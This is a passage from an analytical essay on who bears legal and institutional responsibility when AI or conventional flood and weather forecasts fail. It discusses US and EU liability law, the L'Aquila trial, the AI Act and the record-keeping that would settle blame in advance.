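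Contract claims can be simpler. Baum mentions a company that a court held liable for not supplying the forecasts and warnings its agreement specified. The customer could prove this without arguing about meteorology. A contract can also protect the forecaster. Klein and Pielke report that US courts generally accept clauses limiting liability for ordinary negligence, but read them narrowly. Courts are often hostile to such clauses when the harm was reckless or intentional, or when one side had much more bargaining power.

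Fraud is harder to prove, because a statement about the future is normally not a false statement of fact. But a prediction can be fraudulent if the forecaster knows it is false. In securities law, a prediction can be fraudulent if the forecaster knew it had no reasonable basis, or was reckless about whether it had one.

A company that says "there is a 2% chance of a flood tomorrow" is making a prediction. If it also says "when we say 2%, it floods 2% of the time," it is making a claim about its past record, which a client can check. A company that advertised that record while its own tests showed floods 6% of the time would be exposed to liability even if every individual forecast was honest.

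### What the L'Aquila trial was about

The best-known prosecution over a forecast concerned an earthquake in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. By March 2009 small tremors had been shaking the city for months. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, had alarmed residents by predicting a larger earthquake from measurements of radon gas, a method that seismologists regard as unproven. Italy's civil protection department called its expert commission on major risks to a meeting in L'Aquila on 31 March. In a phone call the day before, which police recorded for another investigation, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, described the meeting as a media operation meant to reassure people.

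The scientists at the meeting didn't rule out a disaster. According to the minutes, Enzo Boschi, the head of Italy's geophysics institute, considered a repeat of the city's great earthquake of 1703 unlikely in the short term but not impossible. But in a television interview recorded shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, said there was no danger. He said the scientific community had told him the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. When the reporter suggested that people could relax over a glass of wine, he agreed.

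The claim about energy was wrong. Each one-unit increase in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so it would take roughly 2,800 magnitude 4 tremors to release as much as one magnitude 6.3 earthquake. A run of small tremors makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely, though the probability of one on any given day remains low.

An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck L'Aquila at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people. Residents had felt two tremors in the hours before it. Many families there customarily left the house after a tremor and spent the night in a car or a square. Relatives testified that this time some victims had stayed indoors because of what the authorities had said.

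Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter, accusing them of assessing the earthquake risk superficially and giving residents false reassurance. The prosecutors never claimed that anyone could have predicted the earthquake. In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had asked for. Much of the world's press wrongly reported that Italy was jailing scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, and scientific societies protested.

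In November 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six experts. It judged their statements by the science of the time and found that the reassurance had come from De Bernardinis. The court upheld his conviction for some of the deaths and reduced his sentence to a suspended two-year term. Italy's highest court confirmed both outcomes a year later.

Pielke (2012) argued soon after the first verdict that the case raised more important issues about the role of scientists in policy and politics than about their legal exposure. The appeals support this view. De Bernardinis was found guilty because he had assured people they were safe despite a small and uncertain risk, and they had acted on his assurance. His guilt didn't depend on how well anyone had estimated the chance of an earthquake. An Italian official who was given a 2% flood probability and announced that there was no danger could face the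 same charge, however well calibrated the model was.

### Is a forecast a product or information?

A person injured by a defective product usually doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. This rule, called strict liability, would help anyone suing over a complex model, because carelessness inside a company is difficult to prove from outside. Courts have been much less willing to apply it to information.

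US courts have treated aeronautical charts as products. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) concerned an airliner that crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. Every number on the approach chart was correct, but its overhead and side views used very different scales while appearing to use the same one. A federal appeals court accepted that this made the chart defective, since a chart's purpose is to let a pilot take in the data at a glance. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court went further and held the publisher liable for a chart that accurately reproduced a faulty government procedure.

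Two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the court refused to treat the book's content as a product, partly because fear of liability could inhibit people from sharing ideas. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, by comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use one. It also suggested in passing that software might be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

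These cases concern private publishers, but shipowners have also sued the US government, alleging that a wrong depth on one of its charts cost them more than $800,000. According to the First Circuit, the trial judge found the government immune because making the chart involved discretion.

A weather model is closer to the compass, because it turns measurements into a result that a trained user acts on at once and nobody reads for its ideas. *Brocklesby* would also make it hard for a company to blame the public data it started from. A language-model forecaster's three paragraphs on why a ceasefire will hold look more like the mushroom book. The forecaster's probability might be a product even if its explanation is not, although both come from the same system. A federal judge in Florida drew a similar line in May 2025, in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide.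 Ruling only on whether the case could proceed, she allowed product claims about the app's design but not claims about the ideas expressed in it.

Even if a forecast is a product, a defect in it is harder to prove than in the chart cases, where one copy was enough to show whether a drawing was to scale. A 2% probability isn't defective merely because the event happened, so the claimant has to find the defect in the model or in its record over many forecasts.

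### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU legislation has settled part of this question. Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, but it does not treat information as a product. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity, an exemption that probably covers some research weather models.

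In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing harmful advice was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the printed paper. The Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatism to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. A flood bulletin on an agency's website would probably be treated the same way, whereas the model that produced the number in it is software.

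Intermediate cases are harder to decide. A company that keeps its model to itself and sends the agency one probability each morning could argue that it sells information and has never put any software on the market. That argument is much weaker if the agency can log in and run the model. The directive also covers digital services that a product needs in order to work, and its preamble gives the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. By analogy, a flood forecast that feeds an automatic barrier could count as part of the barrier if the barrier's manufacturer controls the feed or consented to its inclusion.

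Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage or loss of personal data. It excludes purely financial loss and damage to property used only for business, so an investor who lost money on a bad market forecast cannot claim under it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A flood after a well-calibrated 2% forecast wouldn't make the model defective. The model might be defective if floods it gave a 2% chance happened 10% of the time, particularly if the company hadn't warned users that it performed poorly on record rainfall. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence,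 and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely, unless the company disproves it.

A company can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Given recent research on extremes, a developer could hardly use this defence for a model whose tail calibration was never tested.

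Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law, and its rules cover only products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 directive still applies to older models, though lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software. A heavily retrained version released later would probably count as a new product. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there can't rely directly on the new directive against a private company, because directives bind only states. National courts would have to interpret the old law in line with the new directive as far as its wording allows.

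### When a forecaster is high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before they cause harm. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and declare the system's accuracy. A weather model is not high-risk merely because lives may depend on it. *Adoption of Ethical Principles for Machine Learning in the Meteorological Domain* (Benn-Maksimovic, Schmidt and Mahendran, 2026) concludes that applications built on a forecast might fall under the Act when the forecast itself would not. The paper is part of Destination Earth, an EU programme building detailed digital models of the planet.

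The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples to show which systems count as high-risk. The most relevant category is AI for dispatching emergency services or setting their priorities.

| What the system does | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Identifies flood-prone regions or monitors the weather for signs of a disaster | Not high-risk |
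| Interprets flood or wildfire data to help position crews in advance, with analysts and a commander making the decision | In the category but exempt, because the task is preparatory |
| Predicts how a wildfire will develop and clearly recommends where to send staff | High-risk |
| Links live water levels to the management of locks, to protect roads from flooding | High-risk if the operator is an officially designated critical entity |

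The second and third rows are similar, and in both a person makes the final decision. The draft states explicitly that adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk group. The classification depends on whether the system prepares information or in effect proposes the decision. A flood probability on its own is unregulated, even if the agency always evacuates when it reaches 5%, so that the number practically decides the matter. This seems odd, but the alternative would be to regulate every rain forecast that a fire brigade looks at.

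According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal role of its provider. An agency that bought an ordinary flood model and turned it into a dispatch tool could acquire a provider's duties without knowing as much about the training data as the original developer does.

These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. The Act gives flood victims no right to compensation. It would affect a lawsuit mainly through the Product Liability Directive, under which a court must presume a product defective if it violated mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim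 suffered.

### A 2% forecast, and then a flood

Suppose a public agency buys daily flood probabilities from a private company. One evening the company's model gives a 2% chance that a river will overflow into a town the next day. An evacuation would cost 1 million and prevent 20 million in harm if the river flooded, so the agency evacuates only when the probability is at least 5%. It therefore does nothing, and the river floods. A resident is injured and her house is ruined. A wholesaler loses its stock, and a factory on higher ground stays dry but loses a week's sales because the roads are closed.

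Staying put was reasonable given the agency's information. In 1947 Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, in effect turned the cost-loss rule into a test of fault, under which people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm. At 2% the expected harm is 400,000, well below the cost of evacuating. At 10% it would be 2 million, and failing to evacuate would look negligent. A finding of negligence therefore depends on whether 2% was a defensible number and whether the agency had reason to doubt it.

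The flood itself says something about that, despite the principle that an erroneous forecast is no evidence of fault. Suppose that beforehand there was a 10% chance that the model was badly calibrated, so that floods followed its 2% forecasts 10% of the time. After the flood, that chance is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.10}{0.1\times0.10+0.9\times0.02}\approx 36\%.$$

So the flood is some evidence against the model, but in most civil cases a claimant has to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true. The flood alone would meet that standard only if the chance that the model was badly calibrated had been above 1 in 6 before the flood. Even then, it would not show that anyone had been careless.

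The claimants also have to show that a better forecast would have changed what happened. If a careful forecaster would have said 4%, the agency would still have done nothing, so the claim fails even though the model understated the risk by half. If a careful forecaster would have said 10%, the agency would have evacuated and the resident would probably have escaped injury. Evacuation would not have kept her house from flooding, so she can recover for the house only if a warning would have led someone to protect it.

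| Claim | What the claimant must prove in the United States | What the claimant must prove in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Resident against the agency | That immunity doesn't apply, for instance because the agency broke a binding rule; then carelessness and causation | Whatever national law requires for claims against public bodies |
| Resident against the company | That the company owed a duty to people outside its contract, was careless and caused the harm; or that the model is a defective product | That the software was defective and caused her injury or the damage to her home |
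| Wholesaler against the company | The same as the resident | Usually fault, under national law, because the directive excludes business property |
| Factory against the company | Usually a contract with the company, which it doesn't have | Whatever national law requires for purely financial loss, which is often more than fault |
| Agency against the company | A broken promise or careless work, reliance on the forecast, and a loss that the contract doesn't exclude | Much the same, under national contract law |

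If the agency is federal, the resident's claim against it in the first row would probably fail under *Brown* or the 1928 flood act. If it is a state or local agency, the outcome depends on that state's immunity rules.

To sue the company in the United States, the resident must first show that it owed her a duty of care. The drowned man's family lost to The Weather Channel partly because he was one viewer among millions. The resident has a better argument. Many US courts accept that someone who provides a service to one party, and should recognise that it protects others, can owe those others reasonable care if people relied on it. A company that sells flood probabilities to an evacuation agency knows that they are used to protect the residents of the area.

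The resident's second problem is a lack of evidence. It takes about 15 floods to show that a risk is double the stated one, and no town has records of that many. The company may have enough data if it has kept its forecasts for hundreds of rivers. In the EU, the resident could ask a court to order the company to disclose those forecasts under the new directive. In the United States, she could seek them through pre-trial discovery if her claim survives long enough.

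The company would probably blame the agency, perhaps for using the model on a small river where nobody had tested it. In the United States, this defense could reduce what the company pays or defeat the claim, depending on the state. Under the EU directive, the company would have to pay the resident in full even if the agency was partly to blame, and then try to recover part of the money from the agency.

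## How can responsibility be settled before a forecast fails?

A resident whose house flooded after a model forecast a 2% chance of flooding would have to show that the model was badly calibrated. That requires a record of its past forecasts, which may not have been saved. Nobody can prove after a flood what threshold officials had set for acting on a forecast, either, unless it was written down beforehand. An agency therefore has to decide in advance who is responsible for each part of a forecast and what records they must keep.

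### What each organisation can know and control

Suppose the flood company calculates its probabilities from a national weather service's rain forecasts, and the weather service runs an AI model from an outside developer. Five organisations then contribute to one evacuation decision.

| Organisation | What it can know | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Data provider, such as a centre that publishes a reanalysis | Where gauges are sparse or faulty, and where its rainfall totals are biased | Which readings it accepts and what it tells users about errors |
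| Model developer | What the training data cover and how the model did on extremes withheld from training | Training, testing, the uses it recommends and the timing of new versions |
| Weather service | How the model compares with local observations and with physics-based forecasts | Which models it runs and how it corrects or blends them |
| Flood company | How often floods followed its past forecasts on each river | How it turns rain into a flood probability and how it describes the result |
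| Evacuation agency | What an evacuation costs, who lives near the river and which roads are open | The threshold, the decision and the wording of the public warning |

The developer may never learn that a town evacuates because of its model's forecast, and the evacuation agency may not know which model produced the number it receives. Benn-Maksimovic and colleagues note that companies that build on a forecast may depend on the original developer's documentation to judge their own risks. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) adds that developers often build on general-purpose tools and apply them, sometimes wrongly, to narrow tasks.

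When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to find anyone who is clearly to blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces it in AI to the number of separate parties that build and maintain a system. Suppose the true chance of a flood was 10%. The reanalysis understated heavy rain, the developer's training smoothed out extremes, the weather service based its correction on ordinary days, and the company had never tested its method on small rivers. If each fault cut the flood probability by a third, the agency received

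$$10\%\times\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^4\approx 2\%.$$

If only one of the four organisations had corrected its mistake, the forecast would have been 3%. If two had, it would have been 4.4%, still below the agency's 5% threshold. Each organisation can therefore truthfully say that its own mistake made no difference, although together the mistakes left the town without a warning.

Somebody should therefore be responsible for the final probability as well as for the separate steps. Comparing the final forecasts with actual floods would expose a fivefold error even if nobody knew its cause. The flood company can best make that comparison because it has forecasts for many rivers, but the agency should name a person who checks that the company does so.

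### Do learning systems leave a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think machines that learn create a deeper problem. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine controls how it is built, and the operating manual passes control to the operator by describing what the machine will do. But a machine that keeps learning after its sale changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be blamed for some of the harm they do.

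This argument doesn't fit today's weather models well. The parameters of GenCast and AIFS ENS stay fixed between releases, so a developer can run exactly the model it is about to release on thousands of past days. Nobody can predict what the model will produce before an unprecedented storm, but everyone in the chain can find out whether anyone has tested it on one. People can choose whether to rely on an untested model in such conditions, even though they may not control its output.

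In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Johnson (2014) makes a more general reply by separating the decision to use a machine that nobody fully understands from the decision that nobody will answer for what it does. Matthias treats these as one decision, but the second doesn't follow from the first. Strict liability, for example, already makes companies pay for some harms they could not have prevented. Johnson adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another party that can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. People can set up such a relationship however complicated the machine is.

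Johnson's reply is convincing for weather services and companies, which chose the model and usually had a physics-based alternative. It is less convincing for a town that receives a single forecast from its national service and has no say in how the service produces it. In that case, the weather service should be accountable for its choice of model, and the town for how it used the probability.

If everyone worked carefully and the true chance of a flood was 2%, a flood is bad luck and nobody is at fault. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance, so a town can decide in advance who will pay for repairs.

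### Judging the decision by what people knew

After a flood, people find it hard to see a decision not to evacuate as reasonable. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The average rating was 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found that the outcome affected the ratings.

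The doctor had to decide without knowing the outcome. An inquiry into the 2% forecast should likewise examine what the agency knew that evening, what it could reasonably have found out and whether it followed a sensible rule, since none of these depends on whether the river flooded.

Blaming people for outcomes alone can also make later decisions worse. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how critics faulted American intelligence agencies for missing the signs of the September 11 attacks, and then for seeing weapons in Iraq that didn't exist. An agency blamed for missing a threat tends to warn more readily, which produces false alarms. After complaints about the false alarms, it becomes more reluctant to warn.

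Suppose a flood index averages 2 before floods and 0 on other days, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The table shows the effect of changing the index level at which the agency issues a warning.

| Warning level | Floods preceded by a warning | Other days with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at the start | 84% | 16% |
| 0, after criticism for a missed flood | 98% | 50% |
| 2, after criticism for false alarms | 50% | 2% |

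The index separates dangerous days from safe ones equally well in all three rows. A better index, averaging 3 before floods, could catch 93% of floods with warnings on only 7% of other days. Tetlock and Mellers worry that agencies under constant attack put their effort into defending themselves instead of looking for such improvements.

A serious objection to judging people only by what they knew is that an agency could excuse every flood by saying that unlikely events sometimes happen. The agency also usually controls the evidence of what it knew. Baron and Hershey accept part of this objection. They point out that a bad outcome is fair evidence about the decision when the judge doesn't know what information the decision-maker had, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to hide it. An agency with no records therefore has a weak claim to be judged by its reasoning.

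Committing in advance to what will count as a failure answers much of the objection. Suppose the flood company issues 500 independent forecasts across many rivers, each giving a 2% chance of a flood that year. About 10 floods should follow. The company and the agency could agree that 17 or more will trigger an outside investigation. If the forecasts are calibrated, there is only about a 3% chance of reaching that number by luck, and if the true risk is 4%, the chance is about 78%. The company is still judged on outcomes, but on many of them together, so it can attribute one flood to bad luck but not 20.

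The forecaster shouldn't choose this test alone, since it could choose one it was sure to pass. Tetlock and Mellers recommend that an agency's critics agree to the measures of accuracy beforehand. They also want to separate disputes about probabilities from disputes about values. In the flood example, the company would answer for the accuracy of its 2% forecast, and elected officials for setting the evacuation threshold at 5%.

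### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

Each of the following arrangements would answer a different question after a flood.

| Arrangement | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| An archive of every forecast as issued | What probability the agency received, and how often floods followed similar forecasts |
| A record of model versions | Whether the model had recently changed, and which past results still apply |
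| An action threshold fixed beforehand | Whether officials followed their own rule and, if not, what reason they gave |
| Verification by outsiders | Whether the company's claims about its accuracy were true, and what weaknesses the agency already knew about |
| A physics-based forecast run in parallel | Whether another method gave warning, and how officials handled the disagreement |
| An incident review | Where the error arose and who must correct it |

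An archive of forecasts has to include the days when nothing happened, because nobody can measure calibration from disasters alone. It should also include the final public message, since a company may have sent a 2% probability and an official may have told residents there was no danger. Somebody other than the forecaster should keep a copy.

A version record is most useful if the developer also saves the parameters, inputs and random numbers needed to repeat a forecast. Suppose the 2% came from one flood among 50 ensemble members. Running the same model again with thousands of members might show that the model's flood probability was 6%, enough for an evacuation. At that probability, there is a 19% chance that at most one of 50 members contains a flood. The fault would then lie in using too few members, and retraining the model wouldn't fix it. Investigators could also replace a faulty gauge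 reading with the correct one and see how the forecast changed.

Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026), in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, suggest that methods for explaining a network's output could help those conducting such reviews find out why a forecast failed. They caution that one prediction may have several explanations. An explanation is therefore best treated as a lead to follow up, for instance by rerunning the forecast with different inputs.

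A threshold should allow exceptions, because an official may know something the model doesn't include, such as a broken levee. Recording the reason for an exception when it is made prevents anyone from inventing a better one later. Agencies may still resist fixed thresholds, partly because in the United States a binding rule can weaken their legal immunity. A legislature that wants clear thresholds may have to require them.

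An agency should run its fallback system regularly. If it stopped running its physics-based system two years ago, it probably no longer has the staff or computing time to restart it during a storm. The rule for switching to the fallback should cover missing data and failed calibration tests as well as flags for unfamiliar conditions. But both systems may use the same observations, so a faulty gauge could cause errors in both forecasts. Only the archive of both systems could show whether the agency should have preferred the physics-based forecast, since that forecast could be right about one flood by chance.

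Incident reviews are selective too. Baron and Hershey observe that people don't usually set up inquiries into decisions that turn out well. An agency could correct for this by also reviewing a few randomly chosen days on which it evacuated, or nearly did, and no flood came. On some of those days, reviewers would find the same weaknesses that a disaster exposes, without anyone having died.

### What existing schemes require

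The Destination Earth guidelines of January 2026 cover much of this record-keeping for AI weather models. Schmidt and colleagues use "must" for tracking versions of models and training data, logging changes to datasets, and issuing release notes that explain the known effects of each update. They use the weaker "should" for continuously monitoring accuracy and uncertainty, and for listing which downstream organisations use which version. A developer that discovered a fault could use this list to warn the flood company at once.

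The guidelines also recommend a plan for keeping forecasts available when input data are missing. That plan wouldn't help when a model runs normally but gives bad probabilities, which is more dangerous because nobody notices it. The guidelines don't settle who is accountable to whom either. Benn-Maksimovic and colleagues explain that the project left out accountability as a separate topic because it has less to do with developers' everyday work.

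The guidelines use the word "must", but they have no penalties and are not official EU policy. Contractors wrote them with EU funding. Mahendran and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act doesn't specifically regulate weather forecasting, and they recommend voluntary codes of conduct.

The Association of Certified Meteorologists' *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* makes meteorologists who work as consultants or expert witnesses answerable for their use of AI. They may use it, but they must independently validate its output in each piece of work and be able to explain how they did so. The final opinion must be entirely their own. The association also thinks that experts shouldn't be allowed to support an opinion in court with AI output alone.

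This rule is clear for reconstructing past weather, where a consultant can compare the AI's output with radar and station data. It is harder to apply to a forecast, because nobody can validate a 2% probability from a single evening. The meteorologist would have to check the inputs and the model's record on similar occasions. The statement doesn't cover public warnings and sets no penalty, though a judge deciding whether to admit an expert's evidence might take it into account.

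American bank supervisors have the most developed system for managing models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It advises banks to list their models, assign responsibility for each stage of a model's life, normally validate a model before first use and keep comparing its output with real outcomes. Reviewers should be independent enough to criticise a model and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Banks should also consider the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions. Similar weather models carry the same risk, which their agreement can hide.

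But the current version of the guidance has two large gaps. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly, so it doesn't cover language-model forecasters. Whether it covers a learned model that samples future prices is less clear, because it doesn't define generative AI. Banks must work out suitable controls for excluded systems themselves. KPMG reports that the supervisors plan to request information about these systems, which could lead to further measures.

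None of the three schemes would by itself force the flood company to keep an archive or show it to anyone. The bank guidance comes from the bodies with the most power to enforce it, but they chose not to make it binding. An agency that wants these protections has to put them in a contract.

### When the supplier keeps its model secret

*Forecasting Power* (Norchi and Lynch, 2025) describes an imbalance between public weather agencies and their private suppliers. The agencies have a legal duty to provide forecasts, while a supplier can keep its data, algorithms and trained parameters confidential, change the terms of access or withdraw the service. Banks have a similar problem. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may not share its code, data or methods, but still advises banks to understand the model and check its results.

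An agency can do some of that checking without the company's secrets. It can save each probability it receives and compare it with what the river does. But it can't tell whether a famous flood used as a test was also in the training data, or whether two suppliers' models share the same source of error. It also can't rerun last month's model if the company has replaced it. If a forecast failed in unprecedented conditions, these are the checks an investigation would most need.

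Companies have a legitimate reason to keep their models secret, since a competitor could copy a model that cost millions to develop. A contract can protect that secrecy and still preserve the evidence. The company could deposit each version with an independent body, which would open it only after a serious failure. An outside examiner could inspect the training records under a confidentiality agreement. The agency also needs notice before the model changes and enough time to find a replacement if the company withdraws.

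A small town has little power to demand such terms, but a national weather service buying for hundreds of towns might get them. If a company still refuses, the agency can treat its forecasts as one source among several and not base an evacuation on them alone. If it relies on them anyway, it should record why, because it will have to answer for that choice.
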